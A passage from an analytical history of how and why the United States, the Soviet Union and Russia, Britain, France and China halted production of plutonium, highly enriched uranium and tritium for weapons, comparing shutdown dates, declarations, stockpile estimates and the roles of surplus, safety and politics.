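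DOE wanted to keep the ability to make more plutonium. It could restart the N Reactor from standby in about two years, and it expected to spend $70 million in 1990 on keeping the reactor on standby. It also wanted the Idaho plant, which Herrington promoted as an "insurance policy". The plant would have cost about $1 billion and used lasers to purify lower-grade plutonium.

### Washington refuses a moratorium, then declares one

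By February 1989, a month after George H. W. Bush became president, every American plant for making plutonium, tritium or HEU was shut and needed extensive repairs. *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, 1989) described a campaign by environmental and arms-control groups to use the shutdown to secure a formal two-year moratorium on plutonium production, followed by a treaty with the Soviet Union that would also cover HEU. Their supporters included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Gerard Smith, who in 1960 had supplied Herter with arguments for a cutoff.

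DOE officials acknowledged that stored plutonium and outmoded warheads could supply thousands of new weapons. They still opposed giving up the Idaho plant because they feared an eventual shortage, which they said would be especially severe if no treaty cut the arsenal and freed its plutonium for reuse. Other opponents, including senior administration officials, argued that production limits would hamper deterrence or could not be monitored adequately. The monitoring argument was weak for plutonium, since DOE officials acknowledged that the plants give off an easily identified plume of heated air.

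In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 284 to 138 to urge talks on a verifiable ban, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Plutonium Production* (1989). That September the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered at the United Nations to stop making weapon-grade plutonium and uranium if the United States did the same, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Says Soviets Join U.S. on Chemical Weapons, Issues New Challenge* reported. By Burr's account, the US administration opposed both the plutonium bill in Congress and the moratorium.

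The United States was refusing to promise not to produce plutonium at a time when it could not produce any. A two-year moratorium would have reduced its production by little or nothing, but it would have weakened the case for spending billions on repairs and new plants. Without these, the temporary stop might have become permanent.

Bush changed course on 13 July 1992. Ledogar (1992), *Letter dated 20 July 1992 from the Representative of the United States*, contains the official text, which the American ambassador sent to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The text commits the United States not to produce plutonium or HEU "for nuclear explosive purposes". Its stated aim was to set an example for governments in tense regions, including the Middle East and South Asia. Bush began with the deep cuts in nuclear weapons that he and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had agreed a few weeks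 earlier, but he did not mention a surplus. The arsenal had already fallen from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 13,700, so the reductions whose absence had worried DOE officials were now under way.

Bellamy's *Bush announces new nuclear cut-back* reports that some observers thought Bush's promise to halt production was worth little, because further production made no sense with thousands of warheads awaiting destruction. Experts also noticed that Bush had left out tritium, the one ingredient the United States would have to keep replacing.

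The large official surplus appeared only after the declaration. In September 1994 the U.S. government held 99.5 tonnes of plutonium, 85.0 of them weapon-grade, according to the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012). It declared 38.2 tonnes of the weapon-grade material surplus. GAO counted 52.7 tonnes as surplus in 1997, which is those 38.2 tonnes plus all 14.5 tonnes of the lower grades. The remaining 46.8 tonnes would be enough for 11,700 warheads at 4 kg each, slightly more than the 11,000 or so the government had in 1994. It declared another 9.0 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium surplus in 2007. The two main HEU declarations, in 1996 and 2005, totalled 374 tonnes according to NNSA (2008), about half of what the country held in 1996.

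### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced in London on 7 April 1989 that Moscow had "recently decided to cease this year" the production of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Halts Uranium Output*. By Podvig's account, all HEU production had already stopped in 1988. If so, Gorbachev was promising a concession his government had already made.

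Western governments were unimpressed. A State Department spokesman said the Soviet Union would keep substantial production capabilities. Three weeks later, a member of parliament asked the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, what response she had made. She answered "None," according to Hansard's *HC Deb 28 April 1989 vol 151 c708W* (1989). She explained that the decisions did not affect Soviet weapons capability because the country held stockpiles of both materials and neither decays significantly. She added that some reactors able to make military plutonium would stay open.

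Thatcher made the surplus argument at the time of the halt. But the same argument applied to the United States, whose government was then resisting a moratorium, arguing in part that it would hurt deterrence. If a large stock made the Soviet halt worthless, an American halt should have done almost no harm. The American officials' best reply would have been that Soviet plants could restart quickly and American plants could not.

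Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever declared how much fissile material it made for weapons, as Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, points out. Podvig therefore estimated HEU output from the capacity of the enrichment plants. He added up their separative work to the end of 1987 and subtracted what other users had needed:

| Use of Soviet enrichment | Million separative work units |
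|---|---|
| Total output to the end of 1987 | 400 |
| Fuel for power reactors, including exports | −107 |
| Fuel for submarines, warships and icebreakers | −28.5 |
| Fuel for research reactors | −0.5 |
| Left for weapon-grade uranium | 264 |

At about 210 units per kilogram, 264 million units make roughly 1,250 tonnes of 90 percent HEU. Podvig put the uncertainty in total output at 5 percent, or 20 million units, mostly because the dates of plant upgrades are unclear. Smaller uncertainties for power and naval fuel bring the margin to 22 million units, or about 110 tonnes of HEU. Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste, which adds a separate margin of 40 tonnes. Because independent errors partly cancel, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(110² + 40²), or just under 120 tonnes, so the final estimate is 1,250 tonnes,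 plus or minus 120.

By 1988, reactors, weapon tests and processing losses had used up some 50 tonnes of this, going by Podvig's figures, which left about 1,200 tonnes at the halt. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes, 40 percent of all the weapon-grade uranium the Soviet Union had ever made, and sell the product to the United States as power-reactor fuel. Podvig expected about 655 tonnes to remain when the sale ended in 2013, enough for more than 30,000 warheads at his figure of 20 kg each.

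Plutonium production wound down more slowly. In the summer of 1989, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took a group of American congressmen, journalists and scientists to a closed reactor at Ozersk, in the Urals, to show them that the shutdown had begun, according to von Hippel and Kurokawa (2020), in *Citizen Scientist*. They were the first foreigners ever to visit the city. That reactor had closed in 1987. A second closed a month after the visit, five more in 1990 and two in 1992. This left three of the twelve large plutonium reactors running, all in Siberia, where they also heated nearby cities.

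*The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia* (Diakov, 1994) counts ten of thirteen reactors as closed, probably because it includes a reactor at Ozersk that made tritium. Diakov attributes the closures to nuclear arms reductions. That explanation fits the closures of 1990 and 1992 better than the first, in 1987. The superpowers signed their first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles that year, but no warheads had yet left service under it when the reactor closed.

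Yeltsin promised in January 1992 to end plutonium production by 2000. In June 1994 Russia and the United States signed an agreement to shut the remaining reactors and keep their new plutonium out of weapons, but a dispute over who would pay to replace the reactors' heat kept it from taking effect. Russia stopped producing plutonium for weapons that October, when it announced that it would no longer turn newly separated plutonium into metal for warheads. The defence ministry stopped paying for the material at the same time, according to *Stemming Russia's Plutonium Tide* (Perry 1997).

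The Russian military of 1994 probably had enough plutonium, since it had stopped paying for more, although it was also short of money for things it did want. Perry reports that officials of the atomic energy ministry saw little sense in spending money to keep new plutonium out of weapons, since Russia already had the largest stocks in the world. Podvig puts Soviet output of weapon-grade plutonium at about 145 tonnes. Russia and the United States each agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021).

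### Britain and France

According to the Arms Control Association, Britain stopped making HEU for weapons in 1963 and plutonium in 1989. The plutonium date is surprisingly late, since Douglas-Home had told the Commons in 1964 that military plutonium production was gradually ending. The United States also supplied HEU for British weapons under the 1958 defence agreement. The amount remains secret, and officials deleted it from the public version of the U.S. Department of Energy's uranium accounts.

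Britain had last produced plutonium three years before the American pledge, but its prime minister, John Major, still raised a concern about the plan in talks with Bush at Camp David. On the day of the announcement, Bush wrote to him that they had found wording that would not create problems for Britain, according to an archive's summary of the letter, *Pages 76-78 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023). Major may have worried about pressure to make the same pledge, or about the supply of American material.

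The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, announced his country's halt in April 1995 at the New York conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and presented it as evidence that Britain took its disarmament commitments seriously. The government's 1998 Strategic Defence Review gave the stocks as 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, about 3.5 of them weapon-grade, and 21.9 tonnes of HEU. The review declared 4.4 tonnes of the plutonium to be surplus, but only 0.3 tonnes of this was weapon-grade. Britain kept all of the HEU, partly for submarine fuel.

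France made its last weapon plutonium in 1992 and its last HEU in mid-1996. President Jacques Chirac announced the halt in February 1996, together with the closure of the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and the scrapping of France's land-based missiles. His reason was that France had enough material. France has never published the size of its military stock, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates it at about 6 tonnes of plutonium (±1 tonne) and about 25 tonnes of HEU (±6 tonnes). France has declared none of this material as excess.

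### The gap between stopping and declaring

The table brings the dates and quantities together. The warhead numbers are official for the United States and outside estimates for the other three.

| | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of HEU production for weapons | 1964 | 1988 | 1963 | 1996 |
| End of plutonium production for weapons | 1988 | 1994 | 1989 | 1992 |
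| Declaration | July 1992 | HEU April 1989; plutonium January 1992, as a promise | April 1995 | February 1996 |
| Gap for HEU | 28 years | About a year | 32 years | None; declared months ahead |
| Gap for plutonium | 4 years | None; promised almost 3 years ahead | 6 years | 4 years |
| Warheads at peak | 31,255 (1967) | About 40,000 (1986) | About 500 (1970s) | About 540 (1992) |
| Warheads at declaration | About 13,700 | About 35,000 (1989) | 300 to 400 | About 450 to 500 |
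| HEU stock, all uses | 740.7 tonnes (1996) | About 1,200 tonnes (1988), ±120 | 21.9 tonnes (1998) | About 25 tonnes, ±6 |
| Plutonium | 99.5 tonnes (1994), 85.0 weapon-grade | About 145 tonnes produced | 7.6 tonnes (1998), about 3.5 weapon-grade | About 6 tonnes, ±1 |
| Later declared excess or committed for disposal | 374 tonnes of HEU, 47.2 of weapon-grade plutonium | 500 tonnes of HEU, 34 of plutonium | 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, 4.1 of other grades | None |

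The states stopped production at different times over 33 years, but every declaration came between 1989 and 1996. The timing of the declarations evidently had more to do with the end of the Cold War than with the state of the plants.

The four-year gap for American plutonium reflects the government's wish to be able to resume production. In 1989 officials opposed a two-year pause because they might need more plutonium later, and they relented when the arsenal was shrinking fast enough to supply that plutonium. Britain's six-year gap looks similar, but the only evidence is Major's unease in 1992. The very long HEU gaps are weaker evidence that governments wanted to keep the option of resuming. American enrichment plants kept running for the navy, so the government could have returned to weapon-grade production without keeping anything on standby, and Britain had an American supplier.

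The Soviet Union and Russia did not wait, but they kept the option of producing more. Gorbachev's declaration did not close any enrichment plants. By Podvig's estimates, the four Russian plants had a combined capacity of about 24 million separative work units a year in 1993. If Russia had used all of it for weapons, it could have made about 115 tonnes of HEU a year, enough to replace in less than five years the 500 tonnes it was selling. Yeltsin had eight years to carry out his promise on plutonium.

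The state of the plants may explain why Moscow declared a halt so much sooner than Washington. Moscow's plants worked, so it could take back a promise not to use them. The American plutonium plants were broken, and such a promise would have weakened the case for repairing them. France went furthest towards giving up the option of resuming production, since Chirac closed the enrichment plant when he declared the halt. By then his government was already satisfied that it had enough material.

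Only France said it stopped because it had enough material. The American and British governments cited non-proliferation and disarmament, and Gorbachev called his halt a step towards ending all production of fissile material for weapons. These three governments did not mention a surplus, but that is weak evidence that they had none, because a government gets little credit for giving up something it has too much of.

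### How far the timing claim survives the error margins

Official figures have errors too. The 1994 American plutonium accounts listed 2.8 tonnes more than anyone could find, a gap known as an inventory difference. DOE later recovered 0.4 tonnes while cleaning out old plants and thinks much of the rest went into waste. The government's first figure for total American HEU production, released in 1994, was 994 tonnes, and a later review raised it by 5 percent.

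Outside estimates can be further off. Cochran and Reicher estimated American weapon-grade plutonium at 100 tonnes, almost a fifth more than the 85.0 tonnes the government later reported, although their figure nearly matched the total for all grades. A margin of 10 percent for Soviet HEU is reasonable given Podvig's method, but it is probably best treated as a minimum, since their error was larger even though the United States was the most open of the nuclear powers.

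Even after these corrections, the United States had a surplus of plutonium. Of the 99.5 tonnes it held in 1994, 66.1 were in warheads or at Pantex, where the government stored pits from dismantled warheads. If all of that was weapon-grade, about 19 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium were elsewhere, as metal, scrap and residues. The United States made hardly any pits after 1989, so the quantity outside warheads and pits was probably similar when the reactors stopped. Some of the scrap was too poor to be worth recovering, but 19 tonnes is still several times the inventory difference. The requirement is more uncertain, and would have risen by 14 tonnes if the 1983 forecast had been right.

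France more clearly had plutonium to spare. Its 6 tonnes would fill 1,500 warheads at 4 kg each, almost three times the French peak. Even 5 tonnes at 8 kg per warhead would fill 625, still above that peak. Britain's 3.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium would fill 875 warheads at 4 kg each, against a peak of about 500. At 8 kg each, it would fill fewer than 440, only slightly above most estimates of the British arsenal in the 1990s.

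A surplus is hardest to establish for Soviet HEU in 1988, although the stock was very large, at 1,200 tonnes. The Soviet arsenal peaked at 40,000 warheads. At 25 kg each, they would have contained 1,000 tonnes, leaving 200 tonnes spare, but at 30 kg each they would have contained the entire stock. The 25 kg figure is an average that assigns all the superpowers' material to warheads, so it cannot be used to estimate how much was left over. Thatcher's confidence that the stockpile was ample is some evidence of a surplus, but she was an outsider, and no known Soviet planning paper from before the halt confirms it.

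By 1993 Russia clearly had more HEU than it needed. It would hardly have agreed to sell 500 tonnes, four times Podvig's margin of error, if it had expected to need them. The estimates therefore support the view that Russia had a surplus when it stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994, and they explain why it did not resume HEU production. They do not establish that the Soviet Union had more HEU than its planners wanted when it stopped HEU production in 1988.

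## Was surplus the reason, or did something else stop production?

A state with more material than it needs may still stop production for some other reason. Burr writes that American plutonium production ended in 1988 "mainly for environmental reasons". If so, the surplus that Herrington described that February may have had little to do with it. Other possible causes of production halts are the cost of the plants, Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race, pressure from scientists for a cutoff, and the need to win support for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

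### The reactors at Hanford and Savannah River

The April 1986 explosion at the Soviet power station at Chernobyl made the N Reactor at Hanford look dangerous. Like the Chernobyl reactors, it used graphite to slow its neutrons and had no containment building, the heavy shell that keeps radioactivity in after an accident. All six outside experts who reviewed the reactor for DOE warned that the department had not properly assessed the risk of a hydrogen explosion, and two wanted the reactor closed permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. In December 1986 DOE announced a six-month shutdown for repairs. Its under secretary, Joseph Salgado, said that "national security reasons do not allow the permanent shutdown of the N-reactor".

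By February 1988 the repairs had made the reactor safer, had cost $70 million and were within two months of completion. But DOE wanted to mothball the reactor and save $150 million in operating costs the next year, the Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* reported. Officials said the decision would depend partly on how much plutonium the Pentagon needed. Two of them added that reserves were substantial and that the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, signed two months earlier, could free more. Salgado had earlier called the reactor indispensable, but the country now had less use for its plutonium, and he conceded that month that the country could manage without plutonium production for two years.

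Even after the repairs, radiation was making the graphite swell, and by the mid-1990s the graphite would reach the top of its enclosure, so DOE was giving up only a few more years of operation. People who followed the decision still disagree about why the reactor closed. IEER's *To Reprocess or Not to Reprocess*, by a research group critical of the weapons plants, attributes the closure to the safety problems that came up after Chernobyl. A statement published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, attributes it to the revelation that there was "no critical need" for the plutonium. DOE's own account fits both explanations, at different stages. According to its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (1995), DOE took the reactor out of service for maintenance and safety work, then ordered it onto standby, and stopped preserving it in July 1991 "after evaluating national defense needs".

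Safety was a bigger factor at Savannah River. The three reactors there were more than 30 years old, and early in 1987 it emerged that they had been running at more power than their cooling systems could handle. *Plutonium Politics* (Carothers, 1988) reports that DOE cut the power by a quarter and then by half. That October the National Academy of Sciences reported corrosion, cracks and other signs of "acute aging".

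In August 1988 operators tried to restart one of the three, the P reactor, after four months of maintenance and safety work. Helium-3, a decay product of tritium, had built up inside and was absorbing neutrons, so the chain reaction kept stopping. The operators did not understand why and pulled the control rods further out. Each time, the power surged and then subsided, according to Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones*. DOE found that no surge had exceeded 1 percent of the authorised power, so the immediate danger was small. But John Ahearne, who led the department's safety committee, was angry that nobody had told him and recommended an immediate shutdown. With the P reactor off again and the other two also closed for safety reasons, the United States could not make plutonium for weapons.

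This sequence supports Burr, but DOE did not intend the shutdown to last. In March 1988, weeks after saying the country was awash in plutonium, Herrington told Congress that he planned to raise the power of the Savannah River reactors again, according to Cochran and Reicher. The plutonium surplus had not persuaded him to close them, largely because they also made tritium.

Expense has a similar weakness as an explanation. Smith reported that DOE thought repairing and replacing its weapons plants could cost $52 billion over 20 years, which gave opponents of production a strong argument. But in August 1988, six months after DOE had decided that the N Reactor was not worth its running costs, Herrington proposed spending $6.8 billion on two new reactors. The department was willing to pay for material it thought the country would run out of, chiefly tritium.

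### Tritium as a comparison

Plutonium and tritium came from the same three reactors at Savannah River, so shutting them down stopped production of both. But unlike stored plutonium, stored tritium decays quickly. If safety alone explained the halts, we would expect the government to have treated the two materials alike.

The U.S. government had treated tritium differently from fissile material since 1960, when Eisenhower's officials took tritium out of the cutoff proposal. The Joint Chiefs wanted it kept out in 1961 because nobody could "determine in advance how much the U.S. needs", and a Pentagon paper that November advised against mentioning tritium unless serious negotiations developed. By 1965 the arms control agency's version of a cutoff would have let each side keep making enough tritium to replace what decayed. All three papers are in Burr's collection.

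Campaigners also disagreed about tritium. In the late 1980s J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed to stop making it, so that its decay would set a deadline for negotiating smaller arsenals. A halt in plutonium production left the American and Soviet arsenals as they were, but a halt in tritium production would gradually have disarmed them. According to Smith, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists backed a ban on plutonium production but opposed Mark's idea because it might not affect both countries' weapons equally.

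The tritium reactors had been off for less than nine months when DOE announced that national security would require restarting one before the long-term safety improvements were complete. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cites National Security in Nuclear Reactor Restart* (1988) reported that, according to officials, the country had at most six months' supply of tritium, after which they might have to dismantle some weapons to keep others working. By contrast, DOE left a plutonium reactor off that same year even though its repairs were nearly finished.

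The alarm was exaggerated. In October 1988 Salgado said that tritium supplies were adequate, and by February 1989 the official in charge of weapons programmes thought they would last at least until the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*. But DOE acted on its warnings, spending about $1.7 billion over the next four years or so on repairing the K reactor at Savannah River and almost $900 million on designs for two new reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Arsenal Reductions Allow Consideration of Tritium Production Options* (1993).

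Meanwhile the need for new tritium was disappearing, because each retired warhead's remaining tritium could be recovered and the warhead no longer needed refilling. In 1991 a GAO director, Rezendes, told Congress that supplies would last several years even if no reactor restarted (*GAO's Views on Decreasing Tritium Requirements and Their Effect on DOE Programs*). DOE kept pursuing a restart to show that it could still run its reactors safely. It had also adopted a new tritium reserve in 1990, which substantially raised the official requirement just as the arsenal was shrinking. During an attempt to restart the K reactor in December 1991, 150 gallons of radioactive water leaked. The following April, Energy Secretary James Watkins still expected to approve a restart within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Restart of Reactor That Makes Tritium*.

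Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, decided in March 1993 to keep the Savannah River reactor shut. DOE said it had enough tritium to last beyond the next decade and could no longer afford to keep the reactor as a backup. It did not cite safety. By then it had essentially finished the safety work and thought the reactor could run for more than 20 years. John Tuck, who had overseen the weapons plants under Watkins, said critics should remember that officials had made their decisions before the Soviet Union collapsed (Lippman 1993, *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set*). At Hanford and again at Savannah River, DOE had paid to make a reactor safer and then kept it shut because it no longer needed what the reactor made.

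It may seem odd that a decaying material can be in surplus at all. DOE calculated that its tritium would last until 2012, and the cuts then planned would leave about a quarter of the 1988 arsenal. In the 24 years from 1988 to 2012, decay at 5.5 percent a year leaves

0.945²⁴ ≈ 0.26

of a stock. Tritium that was just enough for the 1988 arsenal would therefore still be enough, in 2012, for an arsenal a quarter of the size. The match is partly luck, since DOE also counted its reserve and warheads do not all use the same amount. But it explains how the country could do without production for so long. A stock of tritium stays ahead of the requirement as long as the requirement falls by more than 5.5 percent a year, and between 1989 and 1992 the American arsenal shrank by about 15 percent a year.

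Such a surplus runs out once the cuts slow down. In December 1998 the energy secretary chose commercial power reactors as the new source of tritium (Department of Energy, 1999). The first tritium from the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee came in 2007 and amounted to 223 grams. By 2025 the station had reached a goal of 3,300 grams every 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. That would be enough to replace what a stock of about 40 kg loses to decay. To reach the goal, the station's owner also had to use its second reactor, which it had permission to do from 2019, according to the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024). In 2026 NNSA announced a record number of tritium extractions. The United States has not resumed making plutonium for weapons.

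Production of both materials stopped in 1988 because the reactors were unsafe, and for almost two decades both stayed in ample supply as the arsenal shrank. They differed in how hard officials tried to restore production, and in what happened when the arsenal no longer shrank fast enough to keep supplies ample.

The comparison is imperfect. Making tritium again required only special rods in a working power station, while making weapon plutonium would also have required a chemical separation plant. The new reactors that Herrington wanted could have made plutonium too, so he had not entirely given up on producing it. But the ease of using power stations cannot explain DOE's heavy spending on the old production reactors before 1993, which it justified by the shortage of tritium.

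### Gorbachev and the scientists

After the Soviet Union stopped making HEU in 1988, its enrichment plants kept running for other customers. The halt therefore shut down no dangerous facilities and saved only part of the cost, so neither safety nor expense can explain it. The remaining explanations are a political decision by Gorbachev or a judgment by his planners that they had enough HEU.

Gorbachev was willing to act without the United States. In 1985 he suspended Soviet nuclear tests, and he continued the suspension although the Reagan administration would not join. Velikhov, the physicist who later took American visitors to the closed reactor at Ozersk, deserves part of the credit. In 1983 he had begun informal talks on disarmament with the Federation of American Scientists, then chaired by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. When critics asked how anyone could know that the Soviet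 tests had stopped, Velikhov suggested that private scientists check. In July 1986 an American team flew to Kazakhstan with seismic equipment, before the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, had discussed the idea. Hardliners in the Politburo objected, and Gorbachev told Velikhov that the project might have to end. According to *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, Velikhov told von Hippel he had answered that the Americans were already there.

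The story shows that a scientist could influence Gorbachev on nuclear weapons, but it concerns testing, and the evidence on production is thinner. In *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*, von Hippel and Bunn credit the talks with preparing several of Gorbachev's unilateral steps, but they do not trace the end of HEU production to the talks, and von Hippel was describing his own work. The timing also fits poorly with a political explanation, because if Gorbachev stopped production to impress the West, he had little reason to wait until April 1989 to announce it. Perhaps the planners cut production first and he then made diplomatic use of it, but no known Soviet document settles the matter.

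Safety may also have been a reason for closing the Soviet plutonium reactors. A June 1988 Los Alamos report, quoted by Smith, called them "old, obsolete and unsafe" and predicted that they would soon close. For most of the closures, safety concerns are hard to separate from the arms reductions that Diakov cites, as they are in the United States.

American scientists and campaigners probably did more to stop production by exposing dangerous plants than by arguing for a treaty. Their call for a plutonium moratorium failed in 1989. But in the early 1980s the Energy Research Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued DOE for trying to restart a mothballed reactor at Savannah River without studying its environmental effects, and the suit delayed the restart by two years. South Carolina joined the suit, which Carothers says made opposition to the plant respectable in the state.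 Former employees then came forward with stories of leaks and near-accidents. The campaigners made production more troublesome for the government but did not change its view of how much material it needed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, and a halt in production was useful evidence that they were keeping their promise to work towards disarmament. Hurd presented the British halt as such evidence at the 1995 conference.

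The dates rule out a larger role for the conference. The United States, Britain and Russia had stopped producing for weapons before it met, and France kept making HEU until mid-1996, a year after the members had extended the treaty. Treaty politics can explain why Britain announced its halt in 1995, but not why its plants had stopped six years earlier.

The treaty had also not led to a halt when it was new. According to Burr, in 1968 Johnson did not approve the arms control agency's recommendation to stress the cutoff in a message to the disarmament conference. The treaty obligation was the same in 1968 and 1995, but by 1995 announcing a halt no longer meant giving up any planned production.

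### Three reactors that kept running

Surplus alone did not stop plutonium production in Russia. By 1994 the defence ministry had stopped paying for new plutonium and the country already had far more than it needed, but its last three plutonium reactors, all in Siberia, kept running. Hot water from the reactors heated the towns around them. The reactor at Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk, was the only source of heat for 70,000 people, and the two at Seversk supplied about 30 percent of the heat used in nearby Tomsk, according to Diakov.

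According to NNSA (2008), the reactors ran to make plutonium until 1993, and their heat was a by-product. After that they kept running to supply heat, but they still produced plutonium.

The operators could not leave the unwanted plutonium in the spent fuel. Engineers had designed the fuel to dissolve easily in acid, and its thin aluminium casing began to leak after a year or so in a storage pond. Once water reached the uranium metal inside, the fuel could corrode and later catch fire in air. Russia therefore kept dissolving about 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year from each reactor and separating the plutonium, as von Hippel and Bunn explain.

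They also describe how hard it was to replace the heat. In autumn 1993 Velikhov brought von Hippel, who was then working at the White House, a plan for a Russian jet-engine maker to build gas turbines for the towns, which would need only about $25 million for retooling. The plan helped bring about the shutdown agreement of June 1994, which is the clearest case of the two scientists influencing production. But new heating plants turned out to cost nearly $700 million, and later estimates reached $1 billion. In 1997 the two governments agreed to convert the reactors to a fuel that Russia could store, for an estimated $160 million. By the end of 1999 the American share alone had risen to $335 million, a Russian safety official was holding up the licence, and Moscow proposed going back to coal.

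The two Seversk reactors closed in April and June 2008, and the Zheleznogorsk reactor on 15 April 2010. Since 1994 the three had made 18 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, 10 at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors*. That would be enough for 4,500 warheads at 4 kg each. Russia has stored the plutonium as oxide and has not used it in weapons.

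These reactors are also evidence that safety problems alone were not enough to stop production. They had no containment building and no emergency cooling system, and von Hippel and Bunn thought them possibly the least safe in the world. Russia had both a surplus and a serious safety problem, but it still ran them for 14 to 16 years because the towns needed heat. The N Reactor at Hanford also had a second product, 860 megawatts of electricity, but it was shut down anyway. The difference is probably that other power stations on the grid could replace its electricity, whereas hot water has to be produced near the towns that use it.

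### What shut the plants, and what kept them shut

Safety problems shut the American reactors. Otherwise, DOE would probably have kept running Savannah River for tritium after 1988 and could have made more plutonium there, even though it already had more than it needed. But safety problems alone would only have paused production, because DOE was prepared to restart a reactor before finishing the repairs. The reactors stayed shut because the arsenal shrank so quickly that retired warheads could supply both tritium and plutonium.

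Gorbachev's diplomacy contributed to the surplus, even if it did not close any American reactors. The plutonium surplus of early 1988 came largely from bad forecasts, but the much larger one of the 1990s, and the temporary surplus of tritium, came from agreements to cut the arsenals. Surplus and politics are therefore not fully separate explanations for the halt in production.

Russia stopped using new plutonium in weapons because military demand ended, and it stopped producing plutonium once other heat sources replaced the reactors. The reason for the Soviet HEU halt of 1988 remains unknown. France is the only case with direct evidence that surplus caused the halt, and that evidence is Chirac's own explanation. There is much better evidence that surplus kept production from restarting. When American tritium began to run short, the government found a new way to make it, but it has not restarted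 plutonium production for weapons, which has been shut down since 1988.

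## What do states do when they want more material than they have?

China is a harder test of how long a halt can last than the United States, which has had plenty of plutonium in store ever since it stopped production. China stopped at about the same time with a far smaller stock, and it may soon need more material for its arsenal than that stock can supply.

### How China stopped

China's plan for 1976–1980 called for higher output of fissile material, and engineers raised plutonium production by 20 percent at Jiuquan, in the Gobi desert, and by 30 percent at a newer reactor at Guangyuan, in Sichuan. Hui Zhang pieced this history together from Chinese sources in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017).

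China's change of direction began in December 1978, when the Communist Party turned from Mao Zedong's policy of preparing for war to economic development, because Deng Xiaoping expected no large world war within twenty years. After 1981 the government lowered its requirements for weapon material. Under guidelines approved in November 1982, the nuclear industry was to meet military needs and work on better weapons instead of larger quantities. The government also abandoned a third plutonium complex, which it had been building in caves under a mountain since 1967.

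The plants then stopped making weapons material one at a time. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou stopped making HEU around 1980 and switched to reactor fuel. The Guangyuan reactor probably shut in 1984 and the Jiuquan reactor by November 1986. In August 1987 a meeting under Vice Premier Li Peng formally decided to "close the reactor and stop reprocessing". Zhang thinks the last HEU plant, at Heping, stopped producing for weapons that year, but he infers this from the wider policy and from conversations with Chinese experts. These dates are less certain than the American ones. An appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of a Swedish institute's yearbook, puts the end of plutonium production in 1991.

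Zhang estimated China's HEU stock much as Podvig did the Soviet Union's. He put China's total enrichment work before 1987 at 3.38 million separative work units. Reactor fuel, nuclear tests, losses and other uses took about 0.7 million, and the remaining 2.7 million would make about 14 tonnes of HEU, plus or minus 3. He also estimated 2.9 tonnes of weapon plutonium, plus or minus 0.6. China stopped producing HEU with roughly 1 percent as much as the Soviet Union, which had about 1,200 tonnes when it stopped a year later.

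China never declared this halt, so it has no public promise to withdraw if it starts again.

### A small stock can still be a surplus

Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, calculates that the old stock holds enough plutonium for about 830 modern warheads and enough HEU for about 700, at 3.5 kg of plutonium and 20 kg of HEU per warhead. At the Cold War averages of 4 kg and 25 kg, the plutonium would be enough for about 725 warheads and the HEU for about 560. China's arsenal stayed in the low 200s for more than three decades. The size of the arsenal that Beijing was planning in 1987 is secret, but the government had limited production to military needs and then did not expand the arsenal. It almost certainly stopped production with more material than its plans required.

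China therefore fits the claim that states stopped once they had a surplus, but its surplus had a different cause. The American surplus of the 1990s appeared because the arsenal shrank. China's arsenal did not shrink, and its stock was tiny by superpower standards, but that stock counted as a surplus because China's leaders had decided that they needed little.

China also shows that a state can stop production while far behind its rivals. The Soviet Union refused a cutoff in 1964, when American officials thought it had about a third as much material as the United States. In 1987 China had about 2 percent as much HEU as the United States, and it stopped alone, without a treaty or inspectors. China fell far short of the relative test in the Joint Chiefs' 1961 paper, but it passed the test in their 1968 paper because it could meet its own requirements.

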